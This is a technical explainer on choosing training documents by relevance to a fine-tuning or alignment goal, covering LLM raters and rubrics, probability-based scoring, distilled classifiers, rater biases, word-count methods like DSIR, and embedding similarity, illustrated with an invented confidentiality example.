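# Selecting training documents by relevance to an alignment or fine-tuning goal

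## How a corpus, a goal and a relevance score fit together

Data selection is the choice of the texts on which a developer trains a machine-learning model. A large language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and its developers start with far more text than they want to use. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Developers discard most of this, partly because training costs money, much of the web is junk, and test questions must not leak into the training data. A developer may also want a model that writes good code, answers tax law questions well or behaves honestly, and may suspect that some documents serve that goal much better than others. Selecting by relevance means scoring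 each document on how well it is expected to serve the goal, then training on the documents that score well.

### The stages of training

A document's usefulness depends partly on the stage of training in which it is used. Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict text from a very large and mixed corpus, and picks up most of its general knowledge and command of language. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and releases the data and code for every stage of the model's development.

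Midtraining continues pretraining on chosen documents, before fine-tuning begins. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the word has no standard definition. They use it for a phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with more specialised data that still include some general text. This general text helps stop the model from forgetting what it has already learned. In the midtraining of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, the share of replayed pretraining text fell from 13% to 9%.

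Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving with a much smaller dataset than pretraining uses, often made up of conversations or of instructions with good responses. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which gives rewards or penalties for the model's own answers. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion for everything later. A thousand essays on medical secrecy would be a negligible share of a pretraining corpus but might be a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set.

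Liu and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of whether the subject of the chosen documents matters, as well as their quality. They pretrained small models on general web text, gave each a different specialised mix in midtraining, fine-tuned them all by the same procedure, and measured the loss, which falls as the model predicts text better. In their largest model, with a billion parameters, a mix containing 20% code cut the loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mix containing mathematics left it at 2.175. On grade-school maths problems, the mathematics mix cut the loss from 0.942 to 0.851, while the code mix cut it only to 0.927. Broad instruction data barely changed either loss. The models are tiny by current standards, but the pattern is hard to explain unless relevance matters.

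### What a constitution is

Goals about conduct are harder to state than a goal like "better at Python", and several developers have written theirs out at length. A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model or to judge its answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them, because the company came to believe that a model needs the reasons to handle situations that no rule covers. Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate synthetic training data: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers.

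OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for behaviour that the company's models do not fully match. The Spec contains hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, rubrics for grey areas, and short examples of good and bad answers. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations, which is the difficult case for anyone choosing training documents.

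In data selection, a constitution can state the goal against which a developer scores other documents. It can also be the corpus from which someone selects principles, for instance for Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles.

### From pool to test

Take an invented example. A developer wants an assistant that protects information given in confidence, and has five items to choose from:

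- (A) an article of a legal code on professional secrecy
- (B) an article defining fraud
- (C) a parking regulation
- (D) a doctor's essay on why she kept a patient's secret
- (E) a news story praising a leak of medical files

These five are the candidate pool. Real pools are many orders of magnitude larger. *ZGCM-1* drew a midtraining schedule of about 600 billion tokens from a pool of 2.86 trillion.

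Next, the developer has to state the goal in a form that a scorer can use. This can be a set of example questions and answers, such as twenty conversations in which a user tries to find out something another person told the assistant privately, each with the reply the developer wants. It can also be a written description, which may be a single sentence, a prompt for a language model that judges documents, or a whole constitution. A trait such as discretion can also serve if the developer can define it, for example with texts that display it and texts that lack it. The goal can also be a benchmark, a published test with an agreed scoring method.

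Data selection always has a goal, even when nobody has written it down. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, argues that ranking a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article by "quality" requires a purpose, and that researchers who filter for quality have one because they keep adjusting their filters until scores on standard benchmarks go up. The Apple researchers made this goal explicit by selecting web documents that resembled benchmark questions. Models trained on data selected for ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten but somewhat worse on broader abilities. When the researchers selected data for 39 other benchmarks instead, the models stayed competitive on the original ten. A narrowly stated goal can therefore produce a narrow model. For example, if the goal is represented by twenty conversations that all take place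 in a hospital, the resulting assistant might protect medical records but talk freely about a user's divorce.

The scorer then assigns each document a number. Albalak and colleagues call this scoring function the utility function; one example they give is the estimated likelihood that a text comes from Wikipedia. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common two-step design that turns every candidate and every target example into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the candidates' lists are to the targets' lists.

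A selection rule turns scores into a training set. It might keep every document that scores above 0.9, include each with a probability equal to its score, or repeat the highest-scoring ones several times. The developer trains on the result and tests the model, in this case by running fresh conversations and counting how often the assistant gives a secret away. The test cases must play no part in the scoring, or the test will only show that the model has seen the answers. For this reason, the Apple researchers took their targets from the benchmarks' training portions and removed from the pool text that overlapped with the test questions.

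### The problem in symbols

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the formal version for fine-tuning. Let $D$ be the candidate pool, $B$ the budget (a number of documents, no relation to item B), and $P_T$ the distribution of cases that make up the target task. Write $\theta_S$ for the model's parameters after training on a subset $S$, and $\ell(\theta_S; z)$ for its loss on a case $z$. The best subset is

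$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = B} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_T}\left[\ell(\theta_S; z)\right].$$

The best subset is whichever set of exactly $B$ documents leaves the model with the lowest expected loss on the target task after training.

Finding $\theta_S$ requires training on $S$, so an exact solution takes one training run per subset. Choosing two items out of five gives ten subsets. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 processors to take their 32-billion-parameter model from the start of training to an evaluated version, at a cost they estimated at $2.75 million. Ten such runs in a row would take about a year and a half. Fine-tuning alone costs far less, but there are still too many subsets to try. Zhang and colleagues selected from a pool of 197,196 instructions with responses, and the number of ways to pick 1,000 of them has more than 2,700 digits.

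$P_T$ is out of reach too. The developer cannot list every conversation in which somebody might fish for a secret. A small target set $Q$ of $M$ examples therefore stands in for the task:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = B} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j).$$

This replaces an unknown average with one that a developer can compute, though it still requires a training run for each subset. Practical methods avoid these runs by scoring documents one at a time, but this ignores how documents interact. For example, a near-copy of item A would score as well as A but add almost nothing to a subset that already contained A.

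Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on test loss that falls as the chosen subset gets closer to the target set. Other terms in the bound limit how useful this guarantee is. The target set may be a poor sample of the real task, and selecting different documents cannot fix that. The chosen documents may be close to the target set but still be noisy or contradict one another. The pool may also lack documents that would teach the skill. The proof assumes a bounded and symmetric loss, and the usual training loss for language models is neither, so the bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the loss. In their experiments, random subsets often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially at larger budgets, so relevance scores mean little unless selecting by them beats random selection.

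### Topic, quality and effect

A score called "relevance" may measure what a document is about, how good it is, or what training on it does to the model. The AI company Reflection measured these separately when it built the pretraining corpus for its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Reflection used three small classifiers to score 97 billion web documents for relevance to mathematics, code and other science, and sorted them by topic using the scores. A language model graded samples for quality from 0 to 4, with a separate handwritten prompt for each subject. Sorting by topic before filtering for quality mattered a great deal, because standard quality rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the technical web documents that Reflection finally kept. Rules designed for prose can wrongly reject a page of equations.

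To measure the effect on training, the engineers trained series of models on English web data ranked by different quality classifiers, then calculated how much computing power a baseline would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, data ranked by the company's own classifier had a 1.35-fold advantage over data ranked by a widely used public one. The engineers made these trials their main criterion because agreement with human judgements of quality does not necessarily predict a benefit in training. In this case, the classifier that agreed best with those judgements also did best in the trials. But the trials measured the effect of a whole way of ranking, and they take too much computing power to run for single documents.

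In the invented pool, item C is off topic, and item B comes close but is a legal text about a different kind of dishonesty. Item E is harder to judge. It is about the disclosure of medical files, so its topic score will be close to those of A and D, and if it is well written, it will also pass a quality filter. But it praises the leak, and a model that learns to predict the praise may become more willing to pass on secrets, though this is only a possibility. The story also contains information about how leaks happen, which a discreet assistant could use, and its effect may depend on the other documents in the training set.

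A little calculus shows how an on-topic document can pull the wrong way. Suppose the model takes one training step on a document $p$, with step size $\eta$. Let $G_p$ be the gradient of the loss on $p$, meaning the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and let $G_q$ be the same for a target example $q$. Training moves the parameters by $-\eta G_p$, and Zhang and colleagues give the resulting change in the loss on $q$ as approximately

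$$L_q(\theta - \eta G_p) - L_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\, G_q^{\top} G_p.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and training on $p$ lowers the loss on $q$. If they point in opposing directions, the loss rises, even if the two texts share many words. LESS, a widely studied selection method, bases its scores on this idea. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect differently. They train briefly on a small target set and rank candidates by how much the loss on each one falls during that training.

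Nayak and colleagues tested how well different measures of distance from a target set predict the loss on that set after training. For each of five tasks, they sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by distance and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 examples from each band. When they computed distance from gradients, the loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. When they used an off-the-shelf text embedding, which places texts of similar meaning close together, the loss showed little pattern, and for one task the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

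Loss on the target set is itself only a proxy for the behavior the developer wants. In the nearest band, the examples chosen by embedding led to better test results than those chosen by gradient on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target set. For the confidentiality goal, a low loss on twenty model replies would mean that the assistant predicts the wording of those replies well. The developer would still have to test whether it keeps a secret when a user presses it to reveal one.

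## Scoring by a language model that reads each document

A developer can describe a goal to a language model and ask it to rate how well a document fits. The model can detect things that a word count misses, such as whether a news story praises or condemns a leak. Running a large model on every page of a web corpus costs too much, so developers usually have it rate a sample, compare some of its ratings with human ones, and train a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier then scores the rest of the pool.

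The best-known versions of this method date from 2024. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of a large web corpus, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier several hundred times smaller learned to copy the ratings. According to *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), this filter let FineWeb-Edu match the next-best open dataset on a broad test of academic knowledge with about an eighth as much training text. QuRating had a model compare texts in pairs, and Ask-LLM prompted a model to judge how useful a text would be for training. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists all three among the main approaches. Other alignment work also uses model raters. In C3AI, a framework for choosing a constitution's principles, a model applies the candidate principles, and for *Teaching Claude Why*,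 Anthropic filtered training transcripts with a model judge.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is the guide that tells the rater what each rating means. For the confidentiality goal, a developer might write either of these:

| Rating | "Is about confidentiality" | "Would teach a reader to respect confidentiality" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The subject does not come up | Teaches nothing about keeping confidences, or makes breaking them look admirable |
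| 1 | One passing mention | Mentions a duty to keep secrets but leaves it vague |
| 3 | A substantial part of the text | States clearly who must keep what secret |
| 5 | The main subject | Shows somebody keeping a confidence under pressure and explains why |

Ratings of 2 and 4 cover the cases in between. Under the first rubric, a careful rater would give 5 to the article on professional secrecy (A) and the doctor's essay (D), perhaps 4 to the story praising a leak of medical files (E), and 0 to the articles on fraud and parking. Under the second, D would still get 5, A would drop to 3 because it states a duty without reasons, and E would drop to 0, the same as the parking regulation. A developer who trains on everything rated 3 or higher would therefore include E under the first rubric but not the second.

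The second wording is closer to what the developer wants, but the rating is still only a prediction of how training on the text would affect a model.

Rubrics used in practice are much longer. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on one of roughly 8,000 words, with examples and rules for deciding between neighbouring categories. General-purpose models did consistently worse with a condensed version. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train models only on material suitable for young schoolchildren, started from American school standards and used automatic search to improve the prompts.

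A detailed rubric can still be wrong for the material. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a model rated documents from 1 to 5 on qualities such as writing style, expertise and educational value. For code, higher ratings did not reliably correspond to better results after training, and the researchers suspect that the rubric led the model to rate tidy boilerplate highly.

### Turning an answer into a score

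The simplest score is the rating the model writes, but it is coarse. On a scale from 0 to 5, a million documents share six values, and a developer who can include only half of the documents rated 4 cannot use the rating to choose among them.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it produces one, and these probabilities hold more detail. Expected-value scoring multiplies each rating $k$ by its probability for document $x$ and adds up the results:

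$$s(x) = \sum_k k \cdot P(k \mid x).$$

If the ratings 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the most likely rating is still 4, but the score is 3.7.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this average consistently beat the single most likely rating. The advantage was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a rating, because the probability then tended to concentrate on one rating and the average ended up close to it. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that the average did better in most of their runs. They compared five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one combination of model and dataset, so a developer has to test the scale as well as the wording.

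A rater can give two texts the same expected score even when it is much less certain about one of them. If it puts half its probability for item E on 0 and half on 5, the expected score is 2.5, the same as for a clearly mediocre text. A developer could have a person review texts with split ratings like this.

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Would this text teach a reader to respect confidentiality?", the usual score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula

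$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q_{\text{yes}}}{q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{no}}},$$

where $q_{\text{yes}}$ is the total probability of all tokens that express "yes", and $q_{\text{no}}$ is the same for "no". If they are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75. A bare "yes" would put this document level with one at 0.99.

Pairwise comparison avoids absolute ratings. The model sees two texts and picks the one that better fits the rubric. To turn many such choices into one score per document, QuRating and its successors use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that document $j$ beats document $i$ depends on the difference between their scores:

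$$P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_i)}}.$$

A small model learns to score texts so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that the large model would choose the higher-scoring text. A one-point difference means a 73% chance, and a two-point difference means 88%. The small model can then score a new document without comparing it to another.

### Checking the rater and copying it cheaply

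Before collecting ratings in bulk, a developer needs some evidence that the rater applies the rubric as a person would. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used just 100 texts to choose its rater, the prompt and the prompt's language. Fifty were labelled by hand. The other 50 were translated from FineWeb-Edu and kept the scores from its classifier, so half of the reference scores came from another model.

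The next step is distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large one's ratings. This is done to reduce cost. *LittleLearner* estimates that rating all of FineWeb-Edu with one of Google's cheaper Gemini models would cost about $46 million.

In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) drew 200,000 documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and had GPT-4.1-mini compare excerpts on six criteria, including factual accuracy and how well the text is structured for teaching. They then trained a four-billion-parameter scorer on 200,000 comparisons. The scorer agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of pairs it had not seen. In tests with a smaller scorer, doubling the comparisons to 400,000 brought almost no improvement.

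The finished scorer rated 322 million documents in about 2,300 hours of processor time. Garrod and colleagues kept those above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure, about 16% of the total, and used them as the web text for training a one-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 39.0% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for a model trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu. A version with a stricter threshold for structure, which the team had set by mistake, reached 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the gain came from two of the nine benchmarks. High agreement with the large model therefore produced a small benefit at best.

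A distilled classifier may also fail outside the material it learned from. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did much worse on Portuguese pages than on English ones, so *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) trained its own on GPT-4o's ratings of 120,000 Portuguese documents.

More recently, Idahl and colleagues have also questioned whether one score is enough. A closely reasoned legal analysis, they point out, may get a low educational score because it is not laid out as a lesson, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted item A. Their small models label each document on 18 properties, including depth of reasoning and commercial bias, and a developer can combine these labels as needed. The largest model takes about ten processor-hours per million documents. Its labels agree well with Gemini 3 Pro's, but that test measures only how faithfully it copies a bigger model.

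A large model's ratings are not always the best data for training a quality classifier. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) trained one classifier on Llama's quality ratings and another on rankings from the Apple researchers' method, which favours documents that resemble benchmark questions. Models trained on the second classifier's selection scored a little over two percentage points higher. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), however, found little difference between classifiers trained on FineWeb-Edu's ratings and those trained on examples of curated text.

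### Ranking sentences that explain a legal term

Legal research is a good test of whether a model can distinguish text that is useful for a purpose from text that only mentions the subject. Lawyers search court decisions for sentences that clarify vague terms in statutes. Thousands of sentences may contain a given term, but many merely repeat the statute.

*Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (Wang and Savelka, 2026) used an existing dataset of 26,959 such sentences, covering 42 terms from the United States Code. Law students had labelled each sentence as having no value, potential value, certain value or high value for explaining the term. Agreement between two legally trained annotators was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sentences were collected because they contain the term, so topic alone cannot rank them.

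The study compared two kinds of scorer. The first was ModernBERT, which Wang and Savelka fine-tuned on the students' labels. ModernBERT is an encoder, a type of model that turns text into numbers for classification instead of writing an answer. The second kind was a general-purpose language model that received a condensed version of the students' guidelines but no training on the task. For each sentence, it wrote out probabilities for the four labels, which were numbered 0 to 3, and the score was the expected value.

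To grade the rankings, Wang and Savelka used normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which rewards a scorer for putting the best sentences near the top. The sentence at rank $i$ with label $r_i$ contributes to

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

A high-value sentence is worth 7 points if ranked first and 3.5 if ranked third. Dividing a ranking's total points by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

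| Scorer | NDCG, top 10 | NDCG, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned (best version) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The title slightly overstates the result, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored below the best fine-tuned encoder and prompting won only with the better models. Encoders can also do better than ModernBERT did here. On the same dataset, *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025) had already reported scores of 0.817 for the top 10 and 0.801 for the top 100 from averaging four fine-tuned copies of DeBERTa, another encoder. The top-10 score nearly equals GPT-5.4's, but the comparison is rough because that paper's formula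 gives a high-value sentence 3 points instead of 7.

The clearer advantage of prompting is that it needs no training labels. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues found that a large encoder needed up to 500 labelled sentences per term to come within two points of its result with the full training set. With four examples in its prompt, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well on the top 10 (0.777) and better on the top 100 (0.853). GPT-5.4 scored the whole dataset in about five minutes, while ModernBERT took three hours to train and then two or three minutes to score. With billions of documents, training time matters much less than scoring time, and the small model scores faster.

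Wang and Savelka found that adding the paragraph around each sentence to ModernBERT's input lowered its top-10 result from 0.53 to 0.28 on terms with many sentences but few useful ones. A scorer may have similar trouble with long documents in which the useful passage is short.

### A legal corpus for a Russian model

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on the Russian company's open model, describes using such classifiers on a working pretraining corpus. Given the number of an article of Russian law, the base model reproduced the provision correctly only 6% of the time. The legal pages in Yandex's web data leaned towards criminal and international law, while users more often had practical questions, including some about administrative law.

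The engineers used a 235-billion-parameter model and several eight-billion-parameter classifiers to label web documents by legal relevance, type of source, area of law, jurisdiction, place in the hierarchy of legal acts, usefulness and text quality. Separate labels let a developer tell a statute in force from a forum post on the same subject, which a single relevance score might not do. A second pipeline followed links to collect legal codes. A model picked out individual articles from the codes, and the engineers removed duplicates and identified repealed provisions. They also generated questions and answers from legal documents and rewrote some documents in the style of a textbook.

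In a small training run, the legal corpus and the generated material together raised the score on Yandex's expert law benchmark by five percentage points. The report does not separate the effect of the classifiers from the rest. In tests of each type of data, the statutes collected through links and the synthetic questions and answers gave the most consistent gains, so the web pages chosen by classifier may have contributed less. A larger experiment, with two trillion tokens per run, raised the law score from 38.0% to 44.7%, but it replaced the whole data mixture, not just the legal part.

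Yandex describes in more detail how it limited the compute needed to filter its general factual corpus. A large model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the engineers trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently. Documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, and the smaller one rejected some of them. Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 processor-hours. Yandex therefore applied permissive filters that needed little compute first, and sent only about 5% of the corpus to the larger classifier. This kept around 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

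*LittleLearner* chose the opposite tradeoff, with filters that let through almost nothing above the intended school level but discarded more than half of the suitable documents. For the confidentiality goal, the choice depends on whether missing a text like D does more harm than admitting one like E.

### Where model raters go wrong

Language models tend to rate relevance higher than people do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) compared human judgements of whether passages answered search queries with those of four small open models. On a relevant-or-not scale, the models rated 19 to 45% of passages higher than people had, and 2 to 11% lower. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right. Expected values from such a rater may still rank documents usefully, but they are not calibrated probabilities.

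Some of this overrating comes from matching words. Yu and colleagues took passages that both humans and models had judged irrelevant and inserted one sentence at the start. When that sentence was the query itself, one model, Gemma, rated most of the passages perfectly relevant. When the sentence answered the query in different words, the models rarely gave the top rating. Two of the four models, Mistral and Qwen, were fairly robust to the copied query. Item E shares much of its vocabulary with A and D, so a weak rater might give it a high score even under the "would teach" rubric.

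Length and style also affect ratings. In the same study, shortening a passage while preserving its meaning lowered its rating, and lengthening a poor one tended to raise it. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The rewrite moved 5 to 7% of the pages above the usual cut-off, depending on which of three educational classifiers scored them.

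They attributed part of the problem to the large model whose ratings the classifiers are trained to reproduce. On 100 pages, human annotators gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did. The researchers had picked the pages where rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the typical gap is probably smaller. A filter that prefers polished writing can still be useful, because badly written pages are often bad in other ways. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help mostly by discarding poor text, and that the text they keep is not especially similar to the high-quality examples they were trained on. But a developer who wants documents that teach discretion also needs the classifier to rank the best documents correctly.

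In Yu and colleagues' tests of pairwise comparison, swapping the order of two passages reversed the models' choice in 24 to 45% of cases, although when the choice stayed the same, it was right 85 to 93% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tested raters on chatbot answers, found that wordy, assertive or flattering answers swayed pairwise choices more than single ratings, even when the prompt told the model to judge only whether the answer followed instructions. To deal with the order effect, Garrod and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and recorded the probability of each choice, which preserves near ties but does not correct a bias toward assertive prose.

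Prompt wording also matters. When Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues improved the definition of the "certain value" label, Qwen chose the right label more often (54% instead of 51%), but its ranking got slightly worse (NDCG for the top 10 fell from 0.777 to 0.766). Tuning a prompt for correct labels may therefore worsen the ranking that selection depends on.

One remedy is to average the scores from several wordings of the prompt. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts and found that, for most of the models, the average score agreed with the reference ratings better than the score from any single prompt. Averaging also multiplies the compute needed by the number of prompts, which is acceptable for a sample that will train a classifier but not for a whole corpus.

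Averaging over different models is less dependable. When Liu and colleagues combined six small raters with equal weights, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.304, lower than the 0.341 of the best single rater in each test. When they used human labels to learn how much weight to give each rater on each example, the correlation rose to 0.383. The lead over the best single rater could have been chance in the original ten tests, but it held up when they added six more.

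## Scoring by similarity of wording and meaning

A developer with a target set can score each candidate without a rubric, by how closely it resembles the target examples. This usually takes much less compute than having a large language model rate every document. Simple counts can measure resemblance in wording, but measuring resemblance in meaning takes a neural network.

### Counting words

The best-known method based on word counts is DSIR, from *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023). It breaks each text into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. A hash function then assigns every word and pair to one of 10,000 buckets, so a text becomes a list of 10,000 counts. Unrelated entries sometimes share a bucket, as "I love" and "love Montreal" do in an example from *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language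 Model Performance* (2025). Hashing therefore adds some noise, but it keeps the method fast.

DSIR next fits two very simple models, one to the target set and one to the candidate pool. Each consists of the share $\gamma_j$ of all entries that fall into bucket $j$. If document $x$ has $z_j(x)$ entries in that bucket, its probability under a model and its weight are

$$p(x) = \prod_j \gamma_j^{\,z_j(x)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}.$$

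Suppose "patient" makes up 1% of entries in the target set and 0.1% in the pool, while "parking" makes up 0.01% in the target set and 0.1% in the pool. Each "patient" multiplies a document's weight by 10, and each "parking" divides it by 10. A document that contains "patient" twice and "parking" once gets a weight of 10 if everything else in it is equally common in both. Words like "the" have little effect because they are about as common in the target set as in the pool.

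Finally, DSIR draws documents at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Taking the documents with the highest weights instead would favour the texts most typical of the target and reduce variety. Xie and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch with Wikipedia and books as the target. It averaged 82.3% on a set of language-understanding tasks with weighted draws, 81.4% with the highest-weighted documents and 80.3% with an unweighted random selection from the pool.

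They also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an older encoder, on text selected separately for each of eight classification tasks. Its average score was 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random text and 83.5 for text chosen by experts. Selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine without a graphics processor.

DSIR has done less well in a recent test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared it with an even simpler filter that uses only single words. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of word $w$ in the target set and $P(w)$ its share in the pool. The cross-entropy

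$$H(Q, P) = -\sum_w Q(w) \log P(w)$$

is low when words that are common in the target are also common in the pool. For every document, the filter calculates how much $H$ would change if that document were removed. Kim and colleagues threw out the 80% of documents that did most to raise $H$, or least to lower it, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from the rest.

With text from FineWeb-Edu, Kim and colleagues' filter produced a 3.3-billion-parameter model that scored 64.6% on the seven target benchmarks. DSIR and random selection both gave 62.8%. On four other benchmarks, the filter gave 45.6%, random selection 44.9% and DSIR 43.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's shortfall on the target benchmarks to a length bias. DSIR's weight multiplies one ratio per entry, so it tends to become more extreme as a document gets longer. Xie and colleagues used pieces of text of equal length,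 which probably hid the problem.

These benchmarks may overstate how well word counts work, because most of them take the answer the model assigns the highest probability, so familiarity with the vocabulary helps directly. Word matching did not predict results on a grammar test, where the corpus with the closest match scored worst. It is also weak for a goal about conduct, because it cannot distinguish sentences that use the same words to make opposite judgments, such as "The doctor was right to keep the secret and the clerk was wrong to leak it" and "The doctor was wrong to keep the secret and the clerk was right to leak it."

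### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Word counts also treat "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated. Text embeddings avoid this. Each one is a vector, or list of numbers, and the usual way to compare the vector $u$ of a target example with the vector $v$ of a candidate is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

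Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the target set for the confidentiality goal has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and the five items have these invented embeddings:

| Item | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: article on professional secrecy | (3, 4) | 25 / (5 × 5) | 1.00 |
| E: story praising a leak of medical files | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
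| D: doctor's essay on keeping a secret | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| B: article defining fraud | (12, 5) | 56 / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |
| C: parking regulation | (4, −3) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

The ranking sorts the texts sensibly by topic. The parking regulation comes last, and the fraud article ranks below the three texts about secrets. But a developer who used it to pick two texts would train on A and E, and leave out the essay that argues for the behaviour the developer wants.

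The numbers are made up, but real embedding models make the same mistake. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested embedding models by giving them a claim and an instruction to find arguments for it or against it. Of the texts that the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned, 39.7% were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and the candidate together, only reduced this to 38.5%.

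Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments lowered the error to 2%, but it also made the model give too much weight to words such as "supporting" and "attacking". On a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training data, including arguments rewritten to take the opposite side, reduced this overcorrection in sufficiently powerful models. For the confidentiality goal, it may be simpler to shortlist texts with embeddings and then have a language model rate them under the "would teach" rubric.

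Cosine similarity has other uses too, such as ranking the values in a constitution by how central they are.

### RDS+: using the language model's own representations

An embedding model is a separate network that somebody has trained to compare texts. A language model also represents text internally, in the lists of numbers called hidden states that it computes for each token. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used these in a method they call RDS+. It takes the hidden states $h_i$ from the model's last layer and averages them over a text of $L$ tokens, with more weight on later tokens:

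$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state of a late token can reflect nearly the whole text, while that of the first token reflects only itself. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between every candidate and every target example.

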